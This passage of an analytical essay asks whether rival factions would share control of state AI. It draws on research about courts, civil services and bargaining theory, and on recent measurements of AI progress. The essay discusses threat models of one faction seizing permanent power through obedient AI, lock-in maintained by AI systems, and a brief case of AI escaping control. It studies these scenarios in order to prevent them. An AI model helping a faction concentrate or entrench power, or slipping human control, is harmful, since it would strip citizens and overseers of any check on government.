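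The insurance theorist's best argument applies before that happens. Svolik's allies get their strength mostly from the regiments, ministries and followers they already have. With state AI, governments still have to decide who will hold the keys, who can retrain the systems and whose approval the systems will require. Factions that don't know who will benefit could design the systems so that each keeps a veto, creating a balance of power that would not otherwise exist. But they would have to do it while generals, officials and engineers could still refuse to hand everything to one leader. In the example, the allies can demand a veto when their chance of a successful rebellion is 60 per cent, but can only request one after that chance has fallen to 10 per cent.

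## Does uncertainty produce lasting constraints? The record of courts and other institutions

No ruling elite is known to have built mutual vetoes into state AI, so the evidence must come from older institutions, above all courts. Researchers can compare how politicians treated judges when their own prospects were uncertain and when they felt safe. Factions that wanted protection from state AI would need it to work years later, under a government that would like to remove it. How long independent courts last therefore matters as much as why politicians create them.

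### What drafters choose when no party dominates

Ginsburg tested insurance theory on eighteen post-communist countries that designed constitutional courts after 1989. He measured the strongest party's dominance by its seat lead over the second strongest, usually in the first election after the constitution. If the theory is right, a party with a large lead should want a weak court. To assess each court's strength, he looked at how many judges it had, how long they served, and whether citizens or ordinary judges could bring cases to it. He reasoned that larger courts deliberate better, long terms protect judges from pressure, and open access gives losers a way to complain.

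All three features moved in the predicted direction, but the results were statistically significant only for court size and an index combining the three. The paper's country figures imply that each extra ten points of lead was associated with about one fewer judge, and that the lead accounted for about a quarter of the variation in court size. The result for judges' terms depends heavily on how life appointments are counted. Ginsburg counted them as eleven years in the three countries that had them, and counting them as twenty would make the relationship only a quarter as strong.

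Eighteen countries are too few to separate the effect of party strength from that of other differences between countries such as Estonia and Mongolia. Most of the elections also came after the drafters had finished, so a large lead may partly reflect the rules they wrote.

The later history of these countries suggests that such constraints may not last. The strongest party's lead was smallest in Belarus, the Czech Republic, Poland, Russia and Slovenia. Belarus adopted its constitution in 1994, but by the end of 1996 a referendum had given President Alexander Lukashenko the right to appoint half of the constitutional court. Russia also became a dictatorship, but more slowly. Hungary was one of Ginsburg's examples of a country with a powerful and accessible court, but in 2012 its government adopted a new constitution that let it pack the court with supporters. Chilton and Versteeg describe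 this as one of a series of attacks on constitutional courts, including Poland's.

A much larger study supports Ginsburg's account of why countries adopt judicial review. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives adoption. They found no general evidence for the rival explanations they tested, which were the influence of ideas, the needs of federal states and the spread of international norms.

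But adopting constitutional review means only that the constitution provides for it. As Ginsburg and Versteeg point out in *Models of Constitutional Review*, nearly three quarters of constitutions in force do so, including many in non-democracies. Many former French colonies in Africa copied France's Constitutional Council and the rule that lets a minority in parliament challenge a law before it takes effect. Many of these countries were one-party states, and for a long time their councils did little.

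In France the same rule changed politics. General de Gaulle, who was confident of his popularity, had designed the council in 1958 so that only a few senior office-holders could bring cases. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, opened it to groups of opposition legislators. After the Socialists won power in 1981, Giscard's side used the council to restrain some of the new government's more radical plans. The contrast with the one-party states suggests that a written constraint works only when there is an organised opposition to invoke it.

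### Eighty-five democracies over time

Epperly and Zeng studied how independent judges were in practice, which is closer to what a worried faction would care about. Their paper, published in the *Journal of Law and Courts* in April 2025, covers 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, with more than 2,200 country-years (one country in one year). They measured independence with an index from 0 to 1 that combines eight existing indicators.

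Their measure of demand for insurance combines how likely leaders are to lose office with how dangerous it is to lose it. They measured the likelihood with a score for electoral competition, which rises with the opposition's unity and its share of the legislature. They multiplied this score by one plus the share of the country's post-war leaders whom opponents had imprisoned, exiled or killed after they left office. A country with a competition score of 0.4 would have a demand of 0.4 if none of its former leaders had been punished in these ways, and 0.8 if all of them had.

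The reasoning behind the measure appears as a formula in Epperly and Zeng's supplement to *The Demand for Insurance*. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to a leader, punishment is worth 0 and a peaceful retirement is worth something in between. The leader should then accept an independent court if

chance of losing × chance of punishment × share of that danger the court removes × value of retirement > premium

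If the leader has an even chance of losing and a one in three chance of being punished after a loss, the court removes three quarters of that danger, and retirement is worth 0.5, then the left side is about 0.06. The leader therefore benefits from the court only if its limits take away less than about 6 per cent of the difference in value between office and prison. At these odds, personal safety alone justifies only mild limits. If an obedient police AI made punishment certain, the leader should accept limits three times as heavy, up to about 19 per cent of that difference.

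Epperly and Zeng first compared each democracy with itself over time. Even after accounting for national income and the age of the democracy, they found that judges were more independent when demand was higher. But the causation could run the other way, since weak courts may be why a country's former leaders ended up in prison.

To deal with this, the researchers used instruments, variables that should change the demand for insurance without affecting courts in any other way. Oil revenue lets a government spend without raising taxes, which makes it harder to vote out. The fate of former leaders in neighbouring countries affects how much a leader fears defeat. They multiplied the two to make one instrument, and made a second using foreign aid in place of oil.

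With both instruments, a rise in demand from the first quartile (0.37) to the third (0.57) was associated with an increase of one standard deviation in judicial independence. Several Latin American countries gained about that much over their whole history as democracies. This is the strongest statistical result in favour of insurance theory, but there are several reasons to doubt its size.

The instruments may affect courts directly, since a government with oil money can reward friendly judges and foreign donors often pay for judicial reform. A Sargan test checks whether different instruments produce compatible estimates, and a low p-value suggests that they don't. Here it was 0.08, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This is weak reassurance, especially because both instruments contain the same information about neighbouring countries. If that shared part is flawed, both estimates could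 be wrong in the same way and still be compatible.

The estimates with instruments are also far larger than those without. Across the alternative measures of demand in the supplement, they range from 0.40 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the researchers followed each country over time without instruments. Errors in measuring demand, which tend to hide real effects, could explain some of the gap, and so could faulty instruments. If the simpler estimates are nearer the truth, the rise from 0.37 to 0.57 would bring a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

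The result also depends heavily on multiplying competition by past punishment. When Epperly and Zeng entered the two as separate variables, using both instruments, each appeared to reduce judicial independence. That model clearly failed the Sargan test, so they rejected it and argued that only the combined measure represents the theory. A sceptic could reply that each variable should still show some sign of the predicted effect on its own.

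The study also treats the premium as the same everywhere. Epperly and Zeng suggest this could matter most where politics feels like a struggle for survival. A party that believes the judges have joined the other side may see judicial independence as a threat, and the theory's prediction could reverse. The data stop in 2006, before the attacks on the Hungarian and Polish courts.

### When close elections make governments lean on judges

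*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter in Maria Popova's book *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012), presents a theory of "strategic pressure," in which weak governments pressure the courts in order to stay in power. An earlier article, *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, argues that competition increases the number of cases whose outcome the government cares about.

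Popova compared about 1,000 decisions by lower courts in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004, including disputes over candidates' registration and defamation suits. Ukrainian governments put more pressure on the courts than Russian ones did, and got more favourable rulings. Insurance theory would predict more restraint in Ukraine, where political competition was closer. Ukraine's constitutional court also had nineteen judges, the most in Ginsburg's sample, but a design that looked strong on paper did not keep politics out of the ordinary courts.

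Two countries can differ in many ways besides political competition. Russian judges may have needed less pressure because they already knew what the Kremlin wanted, and opponents who expected to lose may not have gone to court. The comparison also doesn't imply that a secure government leaves judges alone, and Russia's later history shows that it may not. But it does show that fear of defeat can lead a government to pressure judges rather than protect their independence as insurance against losing power.

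Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, found a similar split in a study of 97 democracies. Strong political competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent ones in developing democracies. Aydın notes that in developing democracies weak protection of civil liberties can threaten the opposition's existence, the state often controls the media, and parties rise and collapse quickly. A government there has more ways to stop its rivals from winning and less reason to expect the same rivals to be around to reciprocate any restraint.

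The study compares countries with one another rather than following each over time, so some other difference between rich and poor democracies could explain its result. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with competition having the same effect everywhere. Epperly and Zeng's estimate averages across rich and poor democracies, so it could be positive even if competition harmed courts in many of them.

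Independent courts might also arise without anyone wanting insurance. Boston and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that some legislatures are too ineffective to make policy or to control the judges. Judges then fill the policy gap, and their independence is a by-product of the legislature's weakness. If this is right, close competition could coincide with strong courts because divided politicians cannot agree on how to curb them, and that protection would last only until one party could act alone.

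### Thirty years of insurance in Mexico

Ernesto Zedillo became president of Mexico in December 1994 with about half of the vote, a poor result for the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed since 1929. Within weeks he pushed through a reform that gave the Supreme Court wide powers to strike down laws and let a third of either chamber of Congress challenge new laws. The reform also retired the sitting justices and cut the court from 26 members to 11. Jodi Finkel, in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2005), treats the reform as protection for a party that could see its hold on power weakening. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

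The party may have wanted insurance or, as Hirschl thinks, lasting influence over the judges. Either way, the court outlasted the government that created it, and presidents from three parties governed under it. In 2023 it blocked President Andrés Manuel López Obrador from transferring the National Guard, a large security force, to the army's control, which is probably its most relevant decision for factions worried about who commands state AI.

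The protection ended when one coalition became large enough to rewrite the constitution. In June 2024 López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won a little over half of the votes for the lower house and nearly three quarters of the seats. They were a few seats short of two thirds in the Senate and made up the difference with defectors. In September they passed an amendment that replaced appointed judges with elected ones nationwide and reduced the Supreme Court to nine members. Another amendment that month put the National Guard under the defence ministry after all.

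In November 2024, seven of the old court's eleven justices supported striking down part of the overhaul, one short of the eight needed to annul it. The 1994 reform had set that threshold so that the court could restrain a government, but not too easily.

Mexicans elected about half of the federal judges, including the whole Supreme Court, on 1 June 2025. Only about 13 per cent of voters took part. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on crib sheets that circulated before the vote, and several had close ties to Morena. The new court began work that September, and the reform scheduled elections for the remaining federal judges for 2027. The court's rulings cover too short a period to show how it would treat a government of another party. But the opposition has lost a safeguard, because appointing a justice used to require the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

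Both reforms fit the theory's account of what parties want. The PRI strengthened the court when the party was losing ground, and Morena remade it at the height of its own power. In the thirty years between, the court's strength depended on no party holding enough seats to amend the constitution alone. Mexico is only one country, and scholars study it partly because it fits the theory so well, but other courts have faced similar trouble. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) reviews recent efforts to limit courts in several established democracies. Judges have often resisted, and some have lost their independence anyway.

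### A new government seeks cover in Indonesia

In Indonesia, the factions that wanted a constitutional court were not those that the usual version of insurance theory would suggest. After the dictator Soeharto fell in 1998, forty-eight parties contested the first free election, and none came near a majority. An assembly chose Abdurrahman Wahid as president, although his party had only 51 of the 462 elected seats in the lower house. In 2001, after two financial scandals and quarrels with his allies, the same assembly removed him.

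His successor, Megawati Soekarnoputri, led the largest party, but it held only a third of those seats, so she could have been removed in the same way. According to *Refining Political Insurance* (Dramanda 2025), her party therefore proposed stricter rules for impeachment. The constitution now allows parliament to remove a president only for breaking the law, and a new constitutional court must first rule on the accusation. The legislature, the president and the Supreme Court each choose three of its nine judges, so that none of them can dominate it.

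The old regime's factions were Golkar, Soeharto's political party, and the bloc of seats reserved for the military and police. They had more to fear from democracy, but they opposed the court. Dramanda concludes that any faction may seek insurance during an unpredictable transition, including one that has just won. The old guard may also have resisted because the armed forces had other ways to protect themselves and did not need judges. That would fit the view that power-sharing depends on who can punish whom.

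Simon Butt, an earlier scholar of the court, doubted that insurance explained the court's creation. He argued that Indonesian politicians knew little about judicial review, and that none of the court's rulings in 465 cases about the 2004 elections favoured the politicians who had created it. Dramanda replies that Indonesian politicians had debated judicial review since 1945, and that politicians seeking insurance should want an impartial court. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because rulings in the founders' favour would also have counted as evidence for it.

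The court's later record is mixed. In October 2023 it changed the age rules for candidates so that President Joko Widodo's son could run for vice-president. The chief justice was the president's brother-in-law, and an ethics panel demoted him for taking part in the case. The son won the election. Less than a year later, the court made it easier for small parties to nominate candidates in regional elections, against the wishes of the governing coalition. Parliament tried to reverse the decision but gave up after large protests.

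### Government jobs and limits on rulers

State AI would do the work of officials more than judges' work, so the history of the civil service is at least as relevant as that of the courts. Under patronage, the winning party hands out government jobs, and the people who get them owe it their loyalty. Merit hiring takes this advantage away from every party that wins office.

Barbara Geddes, in *Politician's Dilemma* (1994), asked when Latin American legislators would vote for such a reform. If two parties control about the same number of jobs, both lose about equally and neither falls behind. A party with far more jobs than its rivals has much more to lose. Geddes compared five South American democracies and found that reforms passed when the largest parties had roughly equal access to patronage. She examined few countries, and her explanation relies more on present equality than on uncertainty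 about the future, so it would hold even if both parties knew how they would do at the next election.

Michael Ting and colleagues come closer to insurance theory in *Elections and Reform* (2013), which studies when American states adopted civil service systems. In their model, two parties compete repeatedly, and the one in office can use officials to help it win. A governing party that expects to lose has reason to adopt a civil service system so that its rival can't use officials the same way. The timing of reform in the states broadly fits the model, although reformers also copied one another and voters were tired of corruption.

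The federal reform illustrates both motives. A disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield in 1881, which turned public opinion against patronage. The Republicans then lost the House of Representatives in November 1882, and Congress passed the Pendleton Act in January 1883, before the new members took their seats. The act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first, but presidents could extend it by order. Merit hiring spread partly because several presidents, from both parties, did so shortly before leaving office to keep their supporters in their jobs.

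Protection extended by presidential order was also easier to withdraw. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a category of policy-related jobs whose holders would be much easier to dismiss. The government later estimated that it would cover about 50,000 positions, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce. The basic reform has lasted more than 140 years, but how many jobs it protects still depends on the president, whose power it was meant to restrain.

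In *Resilient Leaders and Institutional Reform* (2016), Timothy Besley, Torsten Persson and Marta Reynal-Querol studied when countries adopt strong constraints on the executive, such as a legislature that can block the ruler. They argue that leaders who are hard to replace have little reason to accept such limits, and their data from many countries support this. The evidence is suggestive, because a leader's staying power is difficult to observe separately from the institutions that produce it. Still, it agrees with the work on courts and civil services about which leaders resist constraints.

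### What happens without elections

Epperly, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, argues that elections should affect judicial independence more in dictatorships that hold them than in democracies, because losing power is riskier in a dictatorship.

Davis tested insurance theory on dictatorships from 1960 to 2010, including those without meaningful elections. She used the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crisis to estimate each regime's risk of collapse in a given year, then compared this risk with judicial independence in 2,212 country-years. A one-unit rise in estimated risk was associated with 0.015 more independence on a scale from 0 to 1, which was statistically significant but small. Courts were somewhat more independent in single-party regimes than in other dictatorships, and less independent in regimes built around one person.

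The study's measure of risk predicts the fall of the whole regime, but leaders often lose power to their own colleagues while the regime survives. The study does not directly measure that danger, which is the one most relevant to rival factions. Unrest or an ageing leader could also affect judges in ways unrelated to insurance, for example by leaving the government too distracted to control them.

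Davis gives Kazakhstan as an example of a dictator accepting limits. In 2017 President Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up his veto over the country's Constitutional Council. He resigned two years later but kept considerable power until mass unrest in January 2022, when his chosen successor turned against him. A referendum that June stripped Nazarbayev of his constitutional privileges, and a court later sent his nephew to prison for embezzlement. Nazarbayev remained free, but the reformed council did not stop his successor from dismantling most of what he had arranged.

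The evidence from dictatorships is therefore much weaker than that from democracies. It gives some support to the claim that frightened leaders want protection, but little to the claim that they get it. The difference between single-party and personal regimes suggests that shared control of AI has better prospects under a committee of powerful officials than under a ruler nobody can challenge. Such officials may want insurance more, but they are also better able to punish a ruler, so this difference does not help us choose between the two explanations.

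### How far the record applies to AI

The findings about how limits are created apply best to state AI. Parties have accepted limits on their control of courts and government jobs when no side could be sure of keeping the advantage, or when both had about the same amount to give up. A police AI resembles patronage in that every governing party could use it in turn. Geddes's work suggests that an agreement would be easiest before any faction had built up a large lead in using such systems. A ministry that already ran the police AI would, like a party that held most of the government jobs, have more to give up than its rivals.

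Popova's findings may apply even more strongly to AI than to courts, since an unrestricted police AI could do far more than a judge to decide an election. Established democracies would then have less reason to rely on their good record with courts, because that record comes from a time when obedient judges had limited power to keep a party in office.

The record on survival applies less well to AI. Mexico's government took seven months to turn its proposal into law and almost another year to replace the Supreme Court. The process was visible to everyone, and opponents had time to organise. Judges went on strike and others marched, but they still lost. Engineers might change an AI's instructions in an afternoon, so constraints on AI would need a deliberate delay to give an opposition even the chances that Mexico's had.

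These numbers cannot be applied to state AI, because every country-year in the studies comes from a world in which officials and soldiers could refuse to help a government defy a court. No existing data can show how much judicial independence would remain without people who could refuse.

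## How long can factions stay unsure, and what if victory is permanent?

Politicians who set up courts and civil services could usually expect elections to keep their prospects uncertain for decades. Factions bargaining over state AI may learn much sooner who will win. They also face several kinds of uncertainty, which may end at different times, and not all of them encourage factions to share control.

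### Office, technology and obedience

Insurance theory relies on uncertainty about who will hold office. That uncertainty favours shared control as long as the officeholder also commands the state's AI.

Factions may also be unsure who will command the best AI. An army that runs on one company's models could face a ministry with better ones. If either could end up ahead, both have a reason to share control, like the great powers in Forethought's model. But a faction can improve its chances by spending more on research or winning over a leading company, so this kind of uncertainty can also encourage a race.

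The AI might also escape all control, leaving both sides in Forethought's model with a single unit of resources. If that risk is the same under sole and shared command, it lowers the value of winning and of sharing in the same proportion, so neither side has reason to change its choice. A difference in risk can change the choice. If sole command carried a 20 per cent risk of losing control, and shared command only 10 per cent because more people were checking the system, even a side certain to win would prefer half the resources. If the risks were reversed, perhaps because divided command made the AI harder to correct, the stronger side would refuse half once its chance of winning passed 82 per cent, instead of 92 per cent.

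### Why the gain from a deal shrinks

Forethought argues that rivals should settle as early as they can, even if one of them is already well ahead. The argument starts from a shared forecast. Let p be both sides' estimate of the chance that one of them will win. Sensible forecasters cannot expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. If they expected next year's evidence to raise it from 80 to 85 per cent, they should already say 85. News will change the forecast, but the possible rises and falls balance out:

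E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

In words, the expected value of tomorrow's forecast, given today's, is today's forecast.

The surplus S(p), what is left after each side receives its certainty equivalent, is concave in p. Its graph is a hill with its top at even odds and sides that get steeper further out, so a move away from even odds costs more than an equal move back would gain. Averaged over all the news that might arrive, the surplus can therefore only stay the same or fall:

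E[S(pₜ₊₁) | pₜ] ≤ S(pₜ)

Suppose one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and news within a year will move this to either 65 or 95 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 of the 10,000 units. It would be 9,577 at 65 per cent but only 3,688 at 95, an average of about 6,630. Waiting does not reduce the average surplus if no news is due, or if both sides are indifferent to risk and so have no surplus to lose.

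The side that is ahead may still prefer to wait. Suppose the two sides always split the surplus equally, on top of their certainty equivalents:

| When they settle | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Now, at 80% | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| In a year, if the odds have moved to 65% | 5,186 | 4,814 |
| In a year, if the odds have moved to 95% | 8,154 | 1,846 |

The stronger side would get an average of 6,670 units by waiting, almost 900 more than it would get today. The weaker side's average would fall by the same amount, so it wants to settle now.

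A side payment can resolve this. Waiting is a gamble, and both sides dislike gambles. The stronger side values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units, and the weaker side as much as a guaranteed 2,981. These add up to 9,484 of the 10,000 units, which leaves 516 to bargain over. If the weaker side offered 6,750 units today and kept 3,250, both would be better off than if they waited. Factions within a state could use committee seats, ministries or budgets as the side payment.

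### When waiting makes sense

The timing result assumes that both sides see the same evidence, but with AI they often don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a similar gap in a company report from August. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

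If a faction allied with an AI company had private good news, it would expect the public forecast to move in its favor and could get better terms by stalling. Its rivals might then become suspicious of any delay, while a faction eager to sign could give away that it had bad news. An outside assessor that both sides trusted could help by giving them a common estimate without revealing the details behind it.

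The result also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If both are overconfident, evidence can create room for a deal as well as destroy it. They may find no deal that satisfies both today, but if a public test a year later convinced them that the odds were 80 to 20, there would be a surplus of 8,409.

Finally, the model treats enforcement as free and reliable. Suppose that the odds are even and that today's safeguards give an equal split only a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the split fails, the contest goes ahead as before. Each side would value this deal the same as a guaranteed 707 units. If safeguards available next year would hold 90 per cent of the time, waiting for them would be worth about 3,400, even if the odds shifted to 70–30 one way or the other in the meantime. Forethought accepts that the tools for monitoring and enforcing an early deal would be relatively untested.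 Factions could sign early and strengthen the safeguards later, but they would then need the cooperation of whichever side had pulled ahead.

### If the first victory is the last

Stephenson's account of why governments obey courts depends on losing parties being able to return to office. In the earlier example, the later losses from defying the court exactly cancelled the governing party's immediate gain of 20. If each term also carried a 10 per cent chance that somebody would end political competition for good, whatever the party did, those later losses would total only 15, and the party would do better to defy the court. A more patient party would still obey, but if the chance rose above one third per term, no party would obey, however patient it was.

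Lock-in, a victory that later events cannot reverse, therefore gives factions more reason to want protection. But it also removes the later contests that gave the winner a reason to respect that protection.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person could make institutions stable for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Past regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died and their successors changed course, new technology spread new values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. AI systems would not age, and an institution could store copies of them in many places, with error correction to keep their goals intact. If a system seemed to be drifting from those goals, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original or follow the majority view of many copies. Once the institution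 had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could also watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building a competing force.

Finnveden and his co-authors address what would be feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. They are least sure that AI would keep its goals, since researchers do not yet know how to align such systems reliably and cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could protect its values by giving up economic growth and new technology. A faction that had captured one country's AI could hardly do that safely while it had armed neighbours, and it would lack the worldwide dominance that the argument assumes.

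Even a thirty-year lock-in would be bad enough for members of a defeated faction, since it would outlast most of their careers. A winner could also build stability gradually, first securing a few decades and then using them to prepare for the next few centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. This fits Svolik's finding that allies remove many rulers, and it suggests that obedient AI would do more than a longer life to keep a dictator in power.

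Factions could use the same methods to preserve shared control. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. A system built this way could keep enforcing a rule that power must change hands after an election, but the factions would have to agree on that rule before one of them won.

### A transition shorter than a term of office

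*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term would contain forty years of change. Elections would keep their normal schedule, so everyone would know which party was in office throughout. The paper warns that almost everybody in the United States might now accept restrictions on seizing complete control of the government, but that it will be too late to introduce them once it is clear who could gain that power.

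Uncertainty about the speed of AI can therefore create uncertainty about who will win. Suppose that whichever party is in office when AI becomes decisive wins permanently, and that the next election is an even contest. If the governing party thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will become decisive before the election, its chance of winning is 80 per cent, which is 60 plus half of the remaining 40. Under Forethought's logarithmic values, the governing party should accept an equal split unless it is more than about 85 per cent sure that AI will become decisive before the election. Under square-root values, the threshold is about 40 per cent.

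Both parties would then have a reason to influence the timing. The government could gain by rushing AI into the army and police before the election, and the opposition by delaying it until afterwards. In a one-party state with no fixed term for the leader, factions might watch the leader's health or the next party congress instead of an election date.

### How unsure factions are now

AI developers have rarely stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than fifty tests into an index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Many of the score differences were too small to be meaningful, and a company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI, for example, kept first place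 for more than six months because its own o1 overtook its o1-mini.

The gap between countries is also hard to measure. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. A faction within China would struggle to know which developer to back. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the front.

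A faction without an allied company could still use models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap depends on the test, and *How far behind are open models?* put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

These figures show that it is very hard to predict which developer will lead, but factions' prospects may be much easier to predict. A government can buy AI for its police from whichever company is ahead, while an opposition party has no police force to equip. The race between companies makes prospects uncertain mainly for factions tied to one of them.

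Estimates of the speed of progress matter more to a party judging whether it will still be in office. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If the pace then stayed constant, eight years of progress at the old rate would take more than seven years at the low end of that range, four at the central estimate and less than three at the high end. The transition could therefore come well within a four-year term or well after it. Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable, since a seven-month lead at double speed represents as much progress as fourteen months at the old speed.

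The pace of AI progress might not stay constant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress, but that the estimates could be wrong or research could hit a bottleneck. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, American factions already know who will be president when superintelligence arrives. An opposition that expects slower progress can still expect a good chance of being in office by then. At the end of 2026, much of the uncertainty that could support a bargain comes from this disagreement about speed, and each new measurement could reduce that uncertainty.

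### Agreeing before anyone understands the stakes

An early bargain may bind people who do not yet understand what they are giving up, which Forethought treats as the main objection to its own proposal. They may later realise that they reasoned badly even given what they could have known, which is different from the regret that any insurance contract leaves one side with. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A faction might similarly insist on a veto over military AI but give up any say over the AI that collects taxes, then find that its rival can use tax investigations to ruin the faction's supporters.

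The factions could limit the damage from such a mistake by agreeing on rules for a fixed period and negotiating new ones towards its end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Forethought warns that a side that had grown stronger could dictate the new terms, and that both sides might race to improve their position as the deadline approached. Factions could reduce this danger by keeping the old rules in force until everyone accepted new ones, although whoever benefited from the old rules could then block any change.

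Review dates are also harder to choose when technology is speeding up. Ten years may be a reasonable interval at the usual pace but far too long if progress is ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of very rapid progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Factions could tie their reviews to triggers like this, but a faction close to a leading developer would probably be the first to know that one was near.

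Forethought also considers capping how much anyone can commit, and letting an agreed judge, possibly a future AI model, cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. A cap could limit the factions' bargain to the army, police and intelligence services, and leave other uses of state AI to ordinary law. A cancellation clause is riskier, because a faction that gained control of the judge could escape the whole agreement.

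Factions need less foresight for some commitments than for others. They can already see that no faction should be able to retrain the army's AI alone or use the police AI to keep its rivals out of future elections, even though they cannot know how an AI-run administration should divide its budget in twenty years. Committing to those rules early would still let every faction argue for changing the others.

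## Can the bargain hold once one faction is winning?

Factions might agree to share control of state AI while none of them knows who will win, then discover a few years later that one is clearly ahead. The commitment problem is most severe then, because rivals who expect to fall behind might prefer to fight while they still have a chance.

### Why the weaker side may strike first

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studies rivals who know exactly how strong each side is and how this will change. They divide a benefit that arrives every year. Either side can fight to settle the division for good, but fighting destroys part of the benefit, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Powell shows that bargaining can fail under these conditions even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split.

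Suppose an army and a security ministry share power worth 100 a year. A fight would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. At even odds, fighting is worth an average of 40 a year to each, so both would rather split the power equally and get 50. But next year a company allied with the ministry will deliver a system that raises the ministry's chance of winning to 90 per cent. From then on, the ministry could expect 72 a year from a fight and would accept no less, so it can credibly promise the army at most 28.

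The ministry could try to make up for this by giving the army the whole 100 this year. If the army looks more than six years ahead, it still does better to fight now, because 28 a year afterward is too far below 40. The ministry would promise it 45 a year to prevent a fight, and might mean it, but by next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

Powell's general condition for a breakdown is that power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus:

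δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising side could expect from fighting, and M₂ is what the declining side could expect. B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit today. For patient factions in the example, the shift is worth 32 a year (from 40 to 72) and the surplus is 20 (100 minus the two 40s).

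The less of the benefit a fight would destroy, the smaller the shift in the odds of winning needed to break the bargain. If a fight destroys a fifth of the benefit, patient rivals cannot keep the peace through a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys only 5 per cent, a shift of just over 5 points is too much. Capturing an AI system might destroy very little, so even a modest shift might break a bargain over it.

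Slow shifts in power are less dangerous. If the ministry's advantage took ten years to arrive, it could give the army benefits for up to ten years in the meantime. Fighting would then be the better choice only if the army looked more than sixty years ahead. If AI compressed those ten years of change into one, the ministry would lose most of its opportunity to compensate the army.

Risk aversion also helps the bargain hold. If both factions value the yearly benefit by its square root, an even chance of winning a fight is worth only as much to the army as a guaranteed 20 a year, and the ministry's later 90 per cent chance is worth about 65. The ministry could then give the army up to 35 a year without wanting to fight. But the army could not count on getting that much, because its chance of winning a fight would by then be worth less than 1 a year.

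The same problem can lead to coups. *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, by Powell, describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite can overthrow a government of the poor with little loss during an economic crisis. The government would like to promise low taxes in return for peace, but the elite expects taxes to rise again when the crisis ends, so the elite stages the coup while it can. Powell accepts that shifts in power larger than the surplus may seem implausible, because a declining side can usually spend more on its own strength. An army could do this by buying better AI, unless the only seller was its rival's ally.

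### Bargaining over power itself

A rising faction could give up some of its future strength instead of promising not to use it. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) proves that in a simple model with two rivals and no hidden information, shifts in power never lead to war if the rivals can bargain over the sources of power as well as the benefits. In the earlier example, the ministry could give the army equal use of the new system before the system arrived. The odds would stay even, and the ministry would have no reason to break its promise.

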